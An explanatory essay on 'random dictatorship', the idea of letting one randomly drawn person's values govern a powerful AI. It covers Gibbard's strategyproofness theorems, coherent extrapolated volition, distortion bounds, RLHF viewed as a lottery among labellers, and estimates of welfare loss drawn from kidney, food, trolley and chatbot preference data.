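# Letting one randomly chosen person's values govern a powerful AI: what is at stake

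## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

Random dictatorship is a rule for making group decisions in which one member is chosen at random, with everyone equally likely to be picked, and the whole group gets the outcome that person likes best. Economists and political theorists have studied the rule since the 1970s, mostly as a benchmark for other voting rules. They use "dictator" as a technical term for someone whose preferences alone settle the outcome, without implying cruelty or ambition.

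The rule also offers an answer to a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Suppose developers could build a powerful AI, meaning one able to shape the long-run future against any opposition, and could make it follow any values they liked. Somebody would still have to decide whose values it should follow. Under random dictatorship, the developers would pick one person at random, giving everyone an equal chance, and have the AI follow that person's values.

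### What the draw selects

The natural pool is everyone alive, about eight billion people, each with an equal chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, chose the same group for his proposal to combine the values of all living people. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference entry on that proposal, gives the reasons: the living are a simple group for everyone to agree on, the dead cannot protest, and it would be shabby to leave out small children or uncontacted tribes because they are powerless. Combining everyone's values would give one infant's wishes very little weight, but a lottery could let them govern the AI. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, worried that an infant's own wishes might not even include growing into a human adult. A working lottery would need an age limit or a theory of what a baby would come to want. It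 would also face pressure to screen out dangerous people, and any screen gives power to whoever designs it.

In the lottery, the AI takes on the drawn person's values, which are different from their orders. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things an AI might follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and their values, meaning what they believe ought to happen. Following instructions literally can lead to results the person regrets, as it did for King Midas. The AI in the lottery instead works from a model of what the drawn person cares about and applies it to situations they may never think about. The person need not know they were chosen. If they do find out and can also give orders, their behaviour in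 power becomes a further risk.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) define random dictatorship formally in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. In their model, each person *n* has a list of numbers, θₙ, for how much they care about each feature of the AI's choices. An AI system has a matching list, ψ, for how far its choices push those features up or down. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives θₙ·ψ, the welfare that person *n* gets from the system. Each person's ideal is the achievable ψ that makes θₙ·ψ largest. Random dictatorship picks one person at random and deploys a system with that person's ideal ψ.

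Nobody can gain by lying about their values under this rule, which makes it strategyproof. Your report matters only if you are chosen, and then you get the best outcome according to that report, so a false one can only hurt you. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that, under some further conditions, no other rule that treats everyone alike is strategyproof.

### Why anyone considers it

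The case for a lottery starts from moral disagreement. Gabriel argued that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason, and that building it into an AI would therefore mean imposing it. He concluded that the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles, and he examined several. One is to look for principles that most cultures already accept, such as human rights, though the most widely supported rights mostly rule things out and give little guidance on what to aim for. Another is to ask what principles people would choose if they did not know who they would be. A third is to add up everyone's preferences.

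Adding up people's preferences requires a common scale. If one person says that a future without religion would be a catastrophe and another says it would be mildly pleasant, the sum depends on how many units of mild pleasure equal a catastrophe, and no instrument measures that. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, described the same difficulty for one person weighing different moral theories. A theory that absolutely forbids eating pork and a theory that weighs pleasures against pains have no agreed rate of exchange, and if both are taken at face value, whichever claims the higher stakes dominates. Forcing every scale to the same length is possible but creates other problems. The lottery avoids the difficulty because the AI consults only one person's ranking, but it therefore ignores how strongly everyone else feels.

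A random draw also favours nobody in advance, including the people who build the AI. Yudkowsky held that programmers do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else, and a fair draw meets that condition. It fits less well with Gabriel's reasoning. He wanted a fair process so that some people would not simply impose their values on others, but a fair draw still ends with one person's values governing everybody.

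### Before and after the draw

The standard terms for that tension are ex ante, meaning before the random choice, and ex post, meaning after it. Suppose Ana and Ben must take one holiday together, and they toss a coin to choose between the sea, which Ana wants, and the mountains, which Ben wants. Each gives their own favourite 10 points on a private scale and the other's favourite 0. Ex ante, each has an even chance of 10 points, worth 5 on average, and neither has grounds for complaint. Ex post, one has 10 points and the other has 0.

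Suppose there is also a lake that both would rate at 8. The lake is a compromise outcome, meaning one that is nobody's favourite but that nearly everyone rates highly. The coin never selects it, because the coin only chooses between favourites. Yet both would do better with the lake even ex ante, since they would get 8 instead of an expected 5. *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (2023), which uses random dictatorship as a reference model for methods of bargaining, makes the same criticism that the rule does poorly where a clear compromise exists. When a good compromise is available, the lottery can therefore be worse for everyone ex ante, before a name is drawn, and not only for those who turn out to be unlucky ex post.

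### Three choices that change the stakes

The AI could act on what the drawn person values now, or on their extrapolated values, which are what they would want if they learned more, thought longer and understood themselves better. In Arbital's example, a friend asks you for orange juice. You find only lemonade in the refrigerator and bring that, because your friend would have asked for it if they had known there was no orange juice. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his "volition" is box B.

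Harder cases depend on character as well as facts. In one example, Fred decides to kill Steve and sincerely says that he is protecting other people. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A less hateful Fred would look back on the plan with horror, so Yudkowsky left the killing out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky acknowledged that such reasoning can go wrong, because the extrapolation may be unpredictable, contradict itself, or end up so far from the present Fred that he would find it incomprehensible.

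Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), extrapolates the wishes of all humankind and has the AI act where the results agree. For example, nearly everyone might want not to become raw material for paperclips, so the AI would prevent that, but it would not intervene over pizza toppings, on which people might never agree. CEV also considers how strong wishes are, so a strong, clear preference among 10 percent of people might counter a weak, muddled one among 60 percent. The lottery extrapolates only one person's values, so the AI would not need the other eight billion people to agree. Their objections would count only as far as the drawn person would care about them. One person's values are also not obviously easier to extrapolate than humankind's. Yudkowsky thought it might be possible to predict some wishes of a whole population far more reliably than those of any individual.

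Designers must also choose between drawing one person to govern every decision and drawing a new person for each. With a single draw, a group that makes up 1 percent of the pool has a 1 percent chance of deciding everything and otherwise decides nothing. Over a hundred separate draws, it can expect to make about one decision, which is close to proportional representation. But repeated draws help only if no single decision can ruin the rest. If members of that group would use any decision they won to wreck the future, a hundred draws would give them a 63 percent chance of doing so.

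Newberry and Ord considered a similar choice for decisions between moral theories and found a different drawback to deciding issues one at a time. Each side loses the chance to give way where it has little at stake in exchange for getting its way where it has a lot at stake. The result can be a series of decisions that every side ranks below another available series.

No one needs to be drawn if the AI answers many small queries. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that one model can have the same average effect as the lottery by mixing its answers in the right proportions, because any average of achievable effects is itself achievable. But when a single choice settles everything, mixing the answers is itself a lottery.

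CEV and a lottery also differ in how the AI's mandate can end. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point. If humankind's extrapolated wishes were for some other arrangement, or for no AI at all, the system would replace itself or shut down. He distrusted any design that people could enter and not leave. A lottery lacks this exit, because the arrangement ends only if the drawn person's values favour ending it. Designers who want a limited mandate have to build in a time limit or an off switch beforehand. Otherwise the result may be lock-in, where one set of values controls the future and nobody can change or remove it.

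The term "random dictatorship" covers very different proposals, from fixing one person's present opinions for all time to letting a different person's considered judgement guide public spending each year.

### Where the lottery appears

No AI developer or government appears to have proposed holding the lottery. Researchers mostly use it for comparison. Wojtowicz and colleagues use it as their leading example of a strategyproof rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats it as the ideal case of proportional influence. If 30 percent of people like an answer best, the AI gives that answer 30 percent of the time. The lottery satisfies all four of the paper's axioms, but no algorithm can carry it out using only the usual training data, which record how many people prefer one answer to another.

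Pooled comparisons between pairs of answers may not reveal how often each answer would win the lottery. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pairwise comparison is a tie in both populations, yet A would win the lottery half the time in the first and never in the second. Someone who can draw a person at random and question them directly avoids this problem.

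The lottery has also been used, more unusually, as a fallback in bargaining. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, suggested that a person torn between moral theories should imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain as if a lottery weighted by votes will pick the result, although the option with the most votes always wins. Bargaining this way stops a bare majority from ignoring the rest. Newberry and Ord developed the idea and distinguished it from random dictatorship, because their delegates negotiate first and may vote for a compromise.

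Arbital's entry on CEV used the parliament for bargaining between people. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, objected with the case of a few fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. Yudkowsky conceded the point in a note on Arbital, with an example in which the fanatics are 1 percent of the population and the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If everyone else would choose heaven, an ordinary person expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 from the lottery, slightly worse than nothing. Their delegates would therefore hand over practically the whole future in exchange for a promise not to build the hell. The fanatics would have only a 1 percent chance of winning a real draw, but they are certain to win when the lottery is a threat that nobody ever carries out. Cederborg proposed ignoring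 any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of the AI counting it.

The rule relies on one person's extrapolated values, which other writers have discussed as a thought experiment. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, an essay from 2026, argues that traits associated with evil impair a person's capacity for reflection less than many assume. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* takes the opposing view. One commenter on the second essay expected that if AI systems simply follow instructions, competition between people will put someone fairly power-hungry in charge. If so, a random person should be compared with the winner of that competition as well as with an ideal assembly of humankind.

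Whether the draw could ever be defensible depends on three things. The first is permanence, meaning whether people could still undo the result if it went badly. The second is the danger of an extreme draw, meaning a person whose cruel, fanatical or indifferent values most others would find disastrous if the AI carried them out. The third is fairness, and whether an equal chance of being chosen is fair enough when one person's values will decide everyone's future.

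## What the theorems say for and against drawing one person

Economists kept returning to random dictatorship because Gibbard proved that, under certain conditions, it is the only strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike. The same paper also proves what a rule gives up by being strategyproof, and that loss matters a great deal when one draw settles the whole future.

### The result that singles out the lottery

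*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) studies procedures that use ranked ballots to assign a probability to each option, then pick one at random according to those probabilities. Each voter ranks a finite list of options from best to worst, without ties, and may submit any ranking. Such a procedure is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever their preferences and whatever the other ballots.

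Gibbard proved that every strategyproof procedure is a random mixture of two kinds of rule. One kind uses only one voter's ballot. The other can only produce one of two options fixed in advance, for example by a majority vote between them. So a committee could toss a coin and, on heads, adopt the top choice on a ballot drawn at random. On tails, it could draw two options at random and vote between them. Nobody could gain by lying to this committee, though it might well choose an option that everyone dislikes.

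Economists rule that out by requiring ex post efficiency, which means that an option has no chance of winning if everyone ranks some other option above it. With at least three options, every strategyproof and ex post efficient procedure is a random dictatorship, a result Gibbard credited to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. The parts of a procedure that choose between two fixed options violate efficiency because everyone may prefer a third option to both. The parts that depend on one voter satisfy it only if they always choose that voter's favourite. Suppose Kim ranks x above y, and a part that depends only on Kim's ballot sometimes produces y. It would still sometimes produce y if everyone else also ranked x above y, which would violate efficiency.

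A random dictatorship can give people different chances of being drawn. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl 2015) notes that only the random dictatorship with equal chances treats everyone alike.

The theorem assumes at least three options and no ties in people's rankings. With only two options, majority voting is also strategyproof, so the theorem does not single out the lottery. An AI choosing among possible futures would have far more than two. The ban on ties is less realistic, because a drawn person may not care about most of what the AI could do. One remedy, called random serial dictatorship, is to draw a second person to choose among the first person's favourites, then a third, and so on. It is still strategyproof and ex post efficient. Someone who cared only about their own valley would let the next person decide what happens elsewhere.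 But the uniqueness result does not fully carry over to ballots with ties. Brandl proved that no extension of random dictatorship to such ballots is both strategyproof and efficient in a stronger sense that compares whole lotteries.

### Why honesty pays

*Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality* (Zeckhauser, 1973) shows why nobody gains by lying when one ballot is drawn at random. With *m* ballots, each has a 1/*m* chance of being drawn. If you name B instead of your favourite, A, you move 1/*m* of probability from A to B and leave every other option's chance unchanged. Your expected utility changes by (1/*m*)(*v*_B − *v*_A), where *v* is the value you put on each option, and that is negative because you like B less.

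Other rules fail because a vote moved from A to B also changes the chance of some third option, C. Someone who barely prefers A to B but dreads C will then name B if that makes C less likely. For example, suppose a rule gives each option a chance proportional to the square of its first-place votes. You are one of five voters, and you value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0. Two of the others vote for B and two for C. If you vote honestly, A, B and C have chances of 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, and your expected value is 0.51. If you vote for B, B has a chance of 9/13 and C a chance of 4/13, and your expected value rises to 0.62. Under random dictatorship, the same lie would lower your expected value from 0.56 to 0.54.

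Theorists have looked for ways around the result, including reducing the role of chance. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, found that a rule that limits chance in this way and respects unanimous wishes is either dictatorial or open to manipulation.

Another approach is to remove the incentive to lie only for voters whose preferences have a certain shape. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) shows that this gains little if voters like their second choice almost as much as their first. Suppose we want an option to win for certain when all but one of *n* voters rank it first. No ex post efficient rule can do this and keep such voters honest if the gap between their first and second choices is at most 1/(*n* − 2) of the gap between their second and third. That fraction is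 an eighth with ten voters and almost zero with eight billion, so this obstacle would matter much less in a worldwide decision than in a committee.

A third approach narrows the definition of a successful lie. Gibbard counted a lie as successful if it benefits the voter under at least one set of preference strengths that fits their true ranking. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) counts it only if it benefits the voter under all of them. More rules meet this weaker standard, including some that pick any option that beats every rival in head-to-head majority votes and that come close to ex post efficiency. But if ballots may contain ties, no rule that treats all people and all options alike can meet even this standard and also be efficient before the draw.

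### What everyone would give up

Suppose three people each rate their own ideal future 1, the other two people's ideals 0, and a compromise 0.9. The 0.9 means each person would be as happy with the compromise as with a 90 percent chance of their ideal and a 10 percent chance of a future they rate 0.

The lottery gives each of them an expected value of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3, so before the draw all three would prefer the compromise. After the draw, every possible result is efficient, because any change would take away the winner's favourite. Ex post efficiency is therefore a weak guarantee, since it rules out an outcome that everyone likes less than some other but allows a gamble that everyone likes less than an outcome they could have for sure.

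Gibbard proved that, with at least three options, a strategyproof rule that is also efficient before the draw must have a single fixed dictator. His proof generalises cases like this one. Suppose people rate options from 0 to 1, and a rule gives Kim a 1/3 chance of deciding. Everyone else shares a favourite that Kim rates 0, and they rate Kim's favourite 0. Any compromise that Kim rates above 1/3 and the others rate above 2/3 is better for everyone than the draw. Gibbard called the strategyproof mixtures, including random dictatorship, "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions, and concluded that protection against lying requires giving up too much.

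An obvious repair, holding the lottery unless everyone prefers some compromise to it, brings back the incentive to lie. In the example of Ana and Ben, they would now toss a coin between the sea and the mountains unless both preferred the lake. This time Ana rates the lake at 6 out of 10 and Ben rates it at 4. The coin toss is worth 5 to each of them, so Ben refuses the lake. But if Ana pretends that her favourite is a week of caving, which Ben rates at −10, a toss between the mountains and caving is worth 0 to him. He then accepts the lake, and Ana gets 6 instead of 5. The fanatics in Cederborg's objection to the bargaining parliament gain in the same way, though their extreme preferences are sincere.

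The three people could also agree to name the compromise as their favourite. *Probabilistic Voting Theory*, a forum post comparing voting rules that use chance, notes that voting honestly is the best strategy under random dictatorship only if we ignore coalitions. If all three keep the agreement, each gets 0.9. But if one of them names their own ideal instead, that person gets 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.9, or about 0.93, on average, while the other two drop to 0.6, so the agreement needs enforcement. It would also be useless if the AI adopted the drawn person's actual values rather than what they wrote on a ballot.

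### What the lottery is worth to each person

With *n* people, let *a* be your average rating of everyone else's ideal. The lottery's expected value to you is then

1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*a*.

The first term is your chance of being drawn, in which case you get 1. The second covers the draws that pick someone else. For three people who rate each other's ideals 0, the formula gives 1/3, as before. For eight billion people, the first term is one eight-billionth, so the value of the lottery is almost exactly *a*.

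Your equal chance of governing the AI is so small that the lottery's value to you depends almost entirely on how much you would like the world a stranger would choose. If you rate the worlds strangers would choose at 0.7 on average, the lottery is better for you than any compromise you rate at 0.6. If your average is 0.1, almost any tolerable compromise is better than the lottery.

This number varies from person to person. Someone with common hopes and someone with very unusual ones have the same chance of being drawn, but the first can expect to like the result much more. The number also depends on what people want for each other. Two people of different religions might rate each other's ideal worlds highly if each world left room for both faiths. And because *a* is an average, a few disastrous ideals with ratings far below 0 could outweigh many pleasant ones.

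When *a* is fairly high and the compromise is poor, a lottery can be better than the compromise. In *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, Zeckhauser (1969) imagined a club of 101 members who must all attend the same entertainment. Fifty love football, fifty love ballet and one loves musical comedy. The football fans find the musical almost as bad as the ballet, and the ballet lovers find it little better than football. The musical would win a majority vote against either football or ballet by 51 to 50, although 100 of the 101 members would rather toss a coin between football and ballet than see the musical.

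Random dictatorship is nearly the same as that coin toss. If a football fan rates the musical at 0.05 and the ballet at 0, the fan's ratings of the other members' favourites average about 0.49, and the draw is worth about 0.50 to the fan, ten times as much as the musical. The draw does so well here because half the club favours football and half favours ballet. Zeckhauser also showed that if two people prefer opposite extremes and their ratings of the compromise add up to more than 1, no gamble between the extremes is better than the compromise for both of them.

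These examples cannot show whether humankind is more like the club or the three people with nothing in common. That depends on what people want and on whether anyone can find a compromise they would rate above *a*.

### A guarantee that rests on distance

Some theorists have tried to bound how badly the lottery can do, using a measure called distortion, which compares the total welfare a rule delivers with the best total available. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and larger numbers are worse. *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich and Postl, 2015) treats people and outcomes as points in a space, where an outcome is worse for a person the farther it is from them. Distortion is then the expected total distance between people and the chosen outcome, divided by the smallest possible total distance. The paper proves that the lottery, known as random dictatorship,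 has a distortion of at most 3 − 2/*n* for *n* people, while no rule that avoids chance can guarantee less than 3.

For the proof, let C be the outcome with the lowest total cost, and suppose the draw picks Dana. Your distance from Dana's favourite outcome is no more than the length of the route from you to C, then to Dana, then to her favourite. The last leg is no longer than the one before it, because Dana likes her favourite at least as much as C. So Dana's favourite costs you at most your own distance from C plus twice Dana's. Averaging over all pairs of people gives an upper bound of three times the average distance from C, less a small correction for the draws that pick you.

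The bound improves when people strongly prefer their first choice to their second. In the extreme case, each person's perfect outcome is among the options, as it might be for an AI that could build whatever world anyone wanted. The distance from the drawn person to their first choice is then zero, and the bound falls to 2 − 2/*n*.

The detour argument, however, depends on the triangle inequality, under which a direct route is never longer than a roundabout one. Applied to values, this means that two people who are both close to the same compromise must also be fairly close to each other's ideals. The three people in the earlier example violate this. If distance is 1 minus the rating, each of them is 0.1 from the compromise, so each should be at most 0.2 from the others' ideals, but the actual distance is 1. The lottery's expected total distance is 2, compared with 0.3 for the compromise,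 so the distortion is about 6.7, above the theorem's limit of 2.33.

The assumption also excludes the losses that people have most reason to fear. A drawn person might find the compromise almost as good as their ideal, while that ideal is a catastrophe for everyone else. This cannot happen if losses behave like distances, because an outcome can then be very bad for you only if you or the drawn person is far from the compromise. Without some such assumption, distortion has no upper limit, a problem that also arises in AI alignment. The bound is good evidence about choices such as where to build a hospital, where losses do behave like distances, but for a choice between worlds it assumes away much of what is in dispute.

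Even where distances are the right model, other rules now do better than drawing one person. By 2024, the best rule had a guaranteed distortion of about 2.75. *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (Frank, 2026) lowered this to 2.5, and no rule based on rankings can get below 2.1126. Half the time, Frank's rule draws the winner from a "maximal lottery", a set of probabilities that no single option can beat in expected majority votes. If some option beats every rival head to head, the maximal lottery selects it for certain. In the three-person example that option is the compromise, which therefore has a half chance of winning under Frank's rule and no chance under random dictatorship. However, because Frank's rule is ex post efficient but can select something that is nobody's favourite, Gibbard's theorem implies that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their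 rankings.

*Probabilistic Voting Theory* offers a quick test for choosing between maximal lotteries and random dictatorship. Suppose 51 percent of voters prefer one of two options. The test favours maximal lotteries if we think that option should win for certain, and random dictatorship if we think it should win with a probability of 51 percent.

### Taking turns, and drawing only once

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, defend random dictatorship as a sensible answer to many problems of group choice, a point they credit to Salvador Barberà's 1979 work. Choosing the dictator at random gives everyone a chance, which avoids the unfairness of a fixed dictatorship that ignores everyone but one person. They find it especially natural when majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, because any fixed choice then sides with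 one group against the others. They also imagine repeating the draw, so that people take turns as dictator and everyone eventually gets to choose.

Drawing one person at random works well in a small group. If ten colleagues draw a name each working day to decide who picks where they have lunch, each can expect to pick about 25 times in a year of 250 working days.

Turns do not work like this in a population of eight billion, though. Even with a new draw every second, it would take about 250 years to hold as many draws as there are people. Most people would never get a turn, and could benefit only from the turns of others who want similar things.

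Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, are sympathetic to voting with chance but think it suits frequent, minor choices, such as where to eat or which song an internet radio station should play next. They object to using it for rare decisions because, by the law of large numbers, results settle near their average only over many repetitions. When a group draws just once, they argue, cautious voters may prefer a sure outcome to a lottery with a better average. They add that random dictatorship uses chance far more than necessary. It gives every option some chance of winning in almost every election, whereas maximal lotteries use chance only when no option beats all its rivals.

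The strength of the objection depends on what the numbers measure. In the three-person example, the ratings already reflect each person's attitude to risk, because 0.9 describes a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Someone who rates outcomes this way should go by the expected value even for a single draw, since adjusting for their caution again would count it twice. The distortion bound, however, averages costs without allowing for how people feel about gambling. An expected cost of at most three times the minimum is compatible with a small chance of something much worse. A single draw also exposes everyone to the same bad luck at once, leaving nobody unaffected who could help.

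Zeckhauser's 1973 paper comes close to describing the powerful AI case. He called an outcome dictatorial if it is the best possible for some people and the worst possible for the rest. He was willing to accept such outcomes in minor decisions, because people who lose on one issue can win on another. He thought them particularly objectionable when a group makes all its decisions at once, because the losers then have no other issue to win on.

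People would also have to trust whoever organises the draw, because it is hard to demonstrate the fairness of a random procedure that runs only once, as Walsh (2023) points out in *Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin*. Walsh proposed replacing the organiser's draw with a game. Each of *n* people submits a whole number from 0 to *n* − 1, and the remainder after dividing the total by *n* determines who becomes the dictator. If even one person chooses their number at random, independently of the others, everyone has an equal chance. But anyone who finds out the other numbers before submitting their own can make themselves the dictator.

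### If the AI could read people's values

The main theoretical argument for the lottery is that people have no reason to misreport their values, but an AI might not need their reports. Zeckhauser distinguished voting by ballot from procedures in which a central authority already knows everyone's preferences. He showed that no voting system based on self-interested ballots can guarantee an outcome that is both efficient and, in his sense, nondictatorial. An authority that knows how strongly people feel does not have this problem.

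An AI that could read people's values accurately would not have to rely on what they reported, so they could not mislead it by lying. In the three-person example, it would see that all three people rate the compromise at 0.9, and it would choose the compromise. It would not need a common scale for comparing their feelings, because all of them prefer the compromise to the lottery. The lottery's protection against lying would be unnecessary here, and using it would leave each person with, on average, less than half of what they could have had.

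In a large population, some people would probably prefer drawing one person at random to any given compromise, and the AI would then need a way to weigh their wishes against everyone else's. Drawing one person avoids that weighing, but so do maximal lotteries, which also use only rankings. An AI that knew people's true rankings could use maximal lotteries without worrying about manipulation.

Strategyproofness would keep some of its value if the AI had to infer people's values from what they said and did. If people knew that it would combine everyone's apparent values into a compromise, they could exaggerate their demands for years beforehand, as Ana did with her caving holiday, and the AI might believe them. They would have no reason to exaggerate under the lottery.

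## A test of the lottery on real preference data

How much people would lose under random dictatorship depends on what they want, which can't be derived from a theorem. In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated this loss using real people's choices about kidney transplants, food donations, road accidents and chatbot answers. Across the four datasets, the lottery delivered between 58 and 84 percent of the best achievable total welfare. At least among the people who judged chatbot answers, it left some worse off than if the AI had answered by tossing coins.

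### How the model measures welfare

The AI in this model faces a long series of queries, each a choice between two options. One query might be which of two patients should receive a kidney. The first would gain ten more years of life from it than the second, but the second has waited three years longer. Someone who gives 1 point to each year of life and 2 points to each year of waiting prefers the first patient by 10 − 6 = 4 points. If the AI chooses the first patient with a probability of 0.75 instead of tossing a coin, someone with these values gains (0.75 − 0.5) × 4 = 1 point of welfare.

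α(z) lists the differences between the two options in query z, and p(z) is the probability that the AI picks the first. Averaging (p(z) − ½)α(z) over all queries gives ψ, the AI's list of effects. Multiplying ψ by person *n*'s priorities, θₙ, gives their welfare, θₙ·ψ, as before. The model is linear, so points add up across features and queries, and a 50% chance of 10 points is worth 5.

### One model in place of thousands

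One way to hold the lottery among 2,387 people is to train a model for each person's ideal and pick one at random. A single model that mixes its answers can match this lottery on average, and Wojtowicz and colleagues proved when the match is exact. The achievable values of ψ form a solid shape with flat faces and no dents, and each person's ideal is one of its corners. The lottery's expected effect is the average of those corners, so it lies in the shape. If it lies strictly inside, one setting of the model matches it exactly. If it lies on the surface, as it would if everyone had the same ideal, matching it requires the AI to make some choices with complete certainty. This kind of model can only approach certainty, so it can get arbitrarily close to the lottery's expected effect but not match it exactly.

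Linearity also weakens the main theoretical argument for the lottery. Gibbard's theorem assumes that people may rank outcomes in any way. When everyone's utility is linear, more rules are strategyproof, including a separate majority vote on each query. Your vote on one query affects only that query, and your welfare is the sum over all of them, so you never gain by voting against your own preference. A designer who accepts the linear model therefore needs a reason other than strategyproofness to prefer the lottery to majority votes.

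### Pooled feedback as a lottery among labellers

Developers may already be running something close to this lottery when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labellers compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers pool these choices, fit a model that predicts them, and train the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) observed in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that when labellers disagree, this process is an opaque or flawed way of combining their preferences.

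Fitting to pooled choices adjusts the AI until its answers match the labellers' choices on average. Wojtowicz and colleagues worked out that, in their model, the resulting combination has the same average effect as picking a labeller at random for each query and giving the answer that labeller would choose. This holds only if users ask the same mix of queries that the labellers saw.

The procedure becomes a true random dictatorship under two further conditions. Each labeller's share of the labels must be the same on every query, and that share is then their chance of being the dictator. Labellers must also always choose the option they prefer. Real people waver when two answers seem about equally good, and a labeller can gain influence by pretending to be more decisive than they are. In the model, a larger exaggeration always gains slightly more influence, so there is no best amount to exaggerate.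 The procedure's departure from the lottery shrinks exponentially as labellers become more decisive.

Even under ideal conditions, the draw includes only the labellers. According to Conitzer and colleagues, researchers have recruited them through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, which is far from giving everyone alive an equal chance.

Other analyses of RLHF find no lottery. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that an AI trained to maximise the learned score picks the answer that wins the largest average share of comparisons against the alternatives (the highest Borda count). In the simplest case, described in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, slightly more than half of labellers prefer one of two answers, and an AI that maximises the score gives that answer every time instead of in proportion to its support.

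The two accounts differ over how the AI chooses its answers after the fitting. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that it follows the fitted probabilities, so it gives an answer with a fitted probability of 51 percent about 51 percent of the time. The others assume that it picks whichever answer scores highest. Developers often add a penalty for straying from the original model, and the weaker the penalty, the closer the AI comes to always giving the top answer. RLHF therefore resembles random dictatorship only when developers stop well short of maximising the score.

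### Mild majorities and intense minorities

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagined an AI assistant for students applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US programme that helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 percent of users prefer skipping this information by 1 point, while the other 20 percent need it and prefer seeing it by 10 points. Showing it is then worth an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points more per user than leaving it out.

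An assistant that always shows the information scores 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 compared with tossing a coin. The lottery shows it only 20 percent of the time and scores (0.2 − 0.5) × 1.2 = −0.36, so the users as a group would do better with the coin. A majority vote would never show it and would score −0.6. The lottery gives a minority with strong preferences more than majority voting does, but it does not account for how strong those preferences are.

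Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that losses of this kind have no upper limit, whatever chances the designer gives each person. For any fraction, however small, there are preferences that leave the lottery with at most that fraction of the best achievable total welfare. The limit of 3 in the previous section depended on losses behaving like distances, which this model does not require.

In the proof, one person intensely wants something and everyone else mildly wants the opposite, with strengths that cancel out in the total. Everyone also shares a faint wish about something else, and the best policy grants it. But the contested issue determines nearly all of each person's ideal policy, which in this construction does almost nothing for the shared wish. Whoever is drawn, the lottery again neglects the compromise, and the group loses almost all the welfare it could have had because only the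 shared wish offered a net gain.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) found in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that RLHF's distortion is also unbounded if developers do not choose the pairs of answers for comparison independently of one another. The best guarantee they found was for a method that amounts to maximal lotteries, which also did better than random dictatorship in the previous section.

### What four datasets show

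People's recorded choices imply an outcome far from the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each person's θₙ from their own choices, computed each person's ideal, and compared the lottery with the policy that maximises total welfare.

| Choice between | Average lead of the majority | Welfare lost under the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Two kidney patients | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Two chatbot answers | 60 points | 26.0% |
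| Two recipients of donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Two groups in a trolley problem | 41 points | 41.8% |

A lead of 60 percentage points means that people split 80 to 20 on an average query. If 80 percent prefer A and 20 percent prefer B, all equally strongly, the best policy always picks A, while the lottery picks A 80 percent of the time and a coin flip picks it 50 percent of the time. The lottery therefore beats the coin by 0.3 and the best policy beats it by 0.5, so the lottery loses 40 percent of the possible gain. It loses a larger share when the split is closer. The loss for chatbot answers was only 26 percent because the queries that mattered most for total welfare were also the ones on which people agreed most.

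These figures vary in quality. The food data come from 19 people connected with a single donation programme, who made 45 choices each. The chatbot data cover 2,387 people from a larger group spread over five countries. The fitted preferences correctly predicted 88 percent of new choices about kidneys but only 60 percent of those in the trolley problems, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Errors in estimating what each person wants may account for some of the disagreement in the trolley data, and so for some of the 41.8 percent loss.

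Linearity within a single decision seems to matter less. Wojtowicz and colleagues also fitted nonlinear preferences, in which each extra year of life, for example, could count for less than the one before. These predicted choices better overall than linear preferences only in the kidney data. Deploying an AI that wrongly treated preferences as linear reduced total welfare by at most 4 percent in any of the four datasets.

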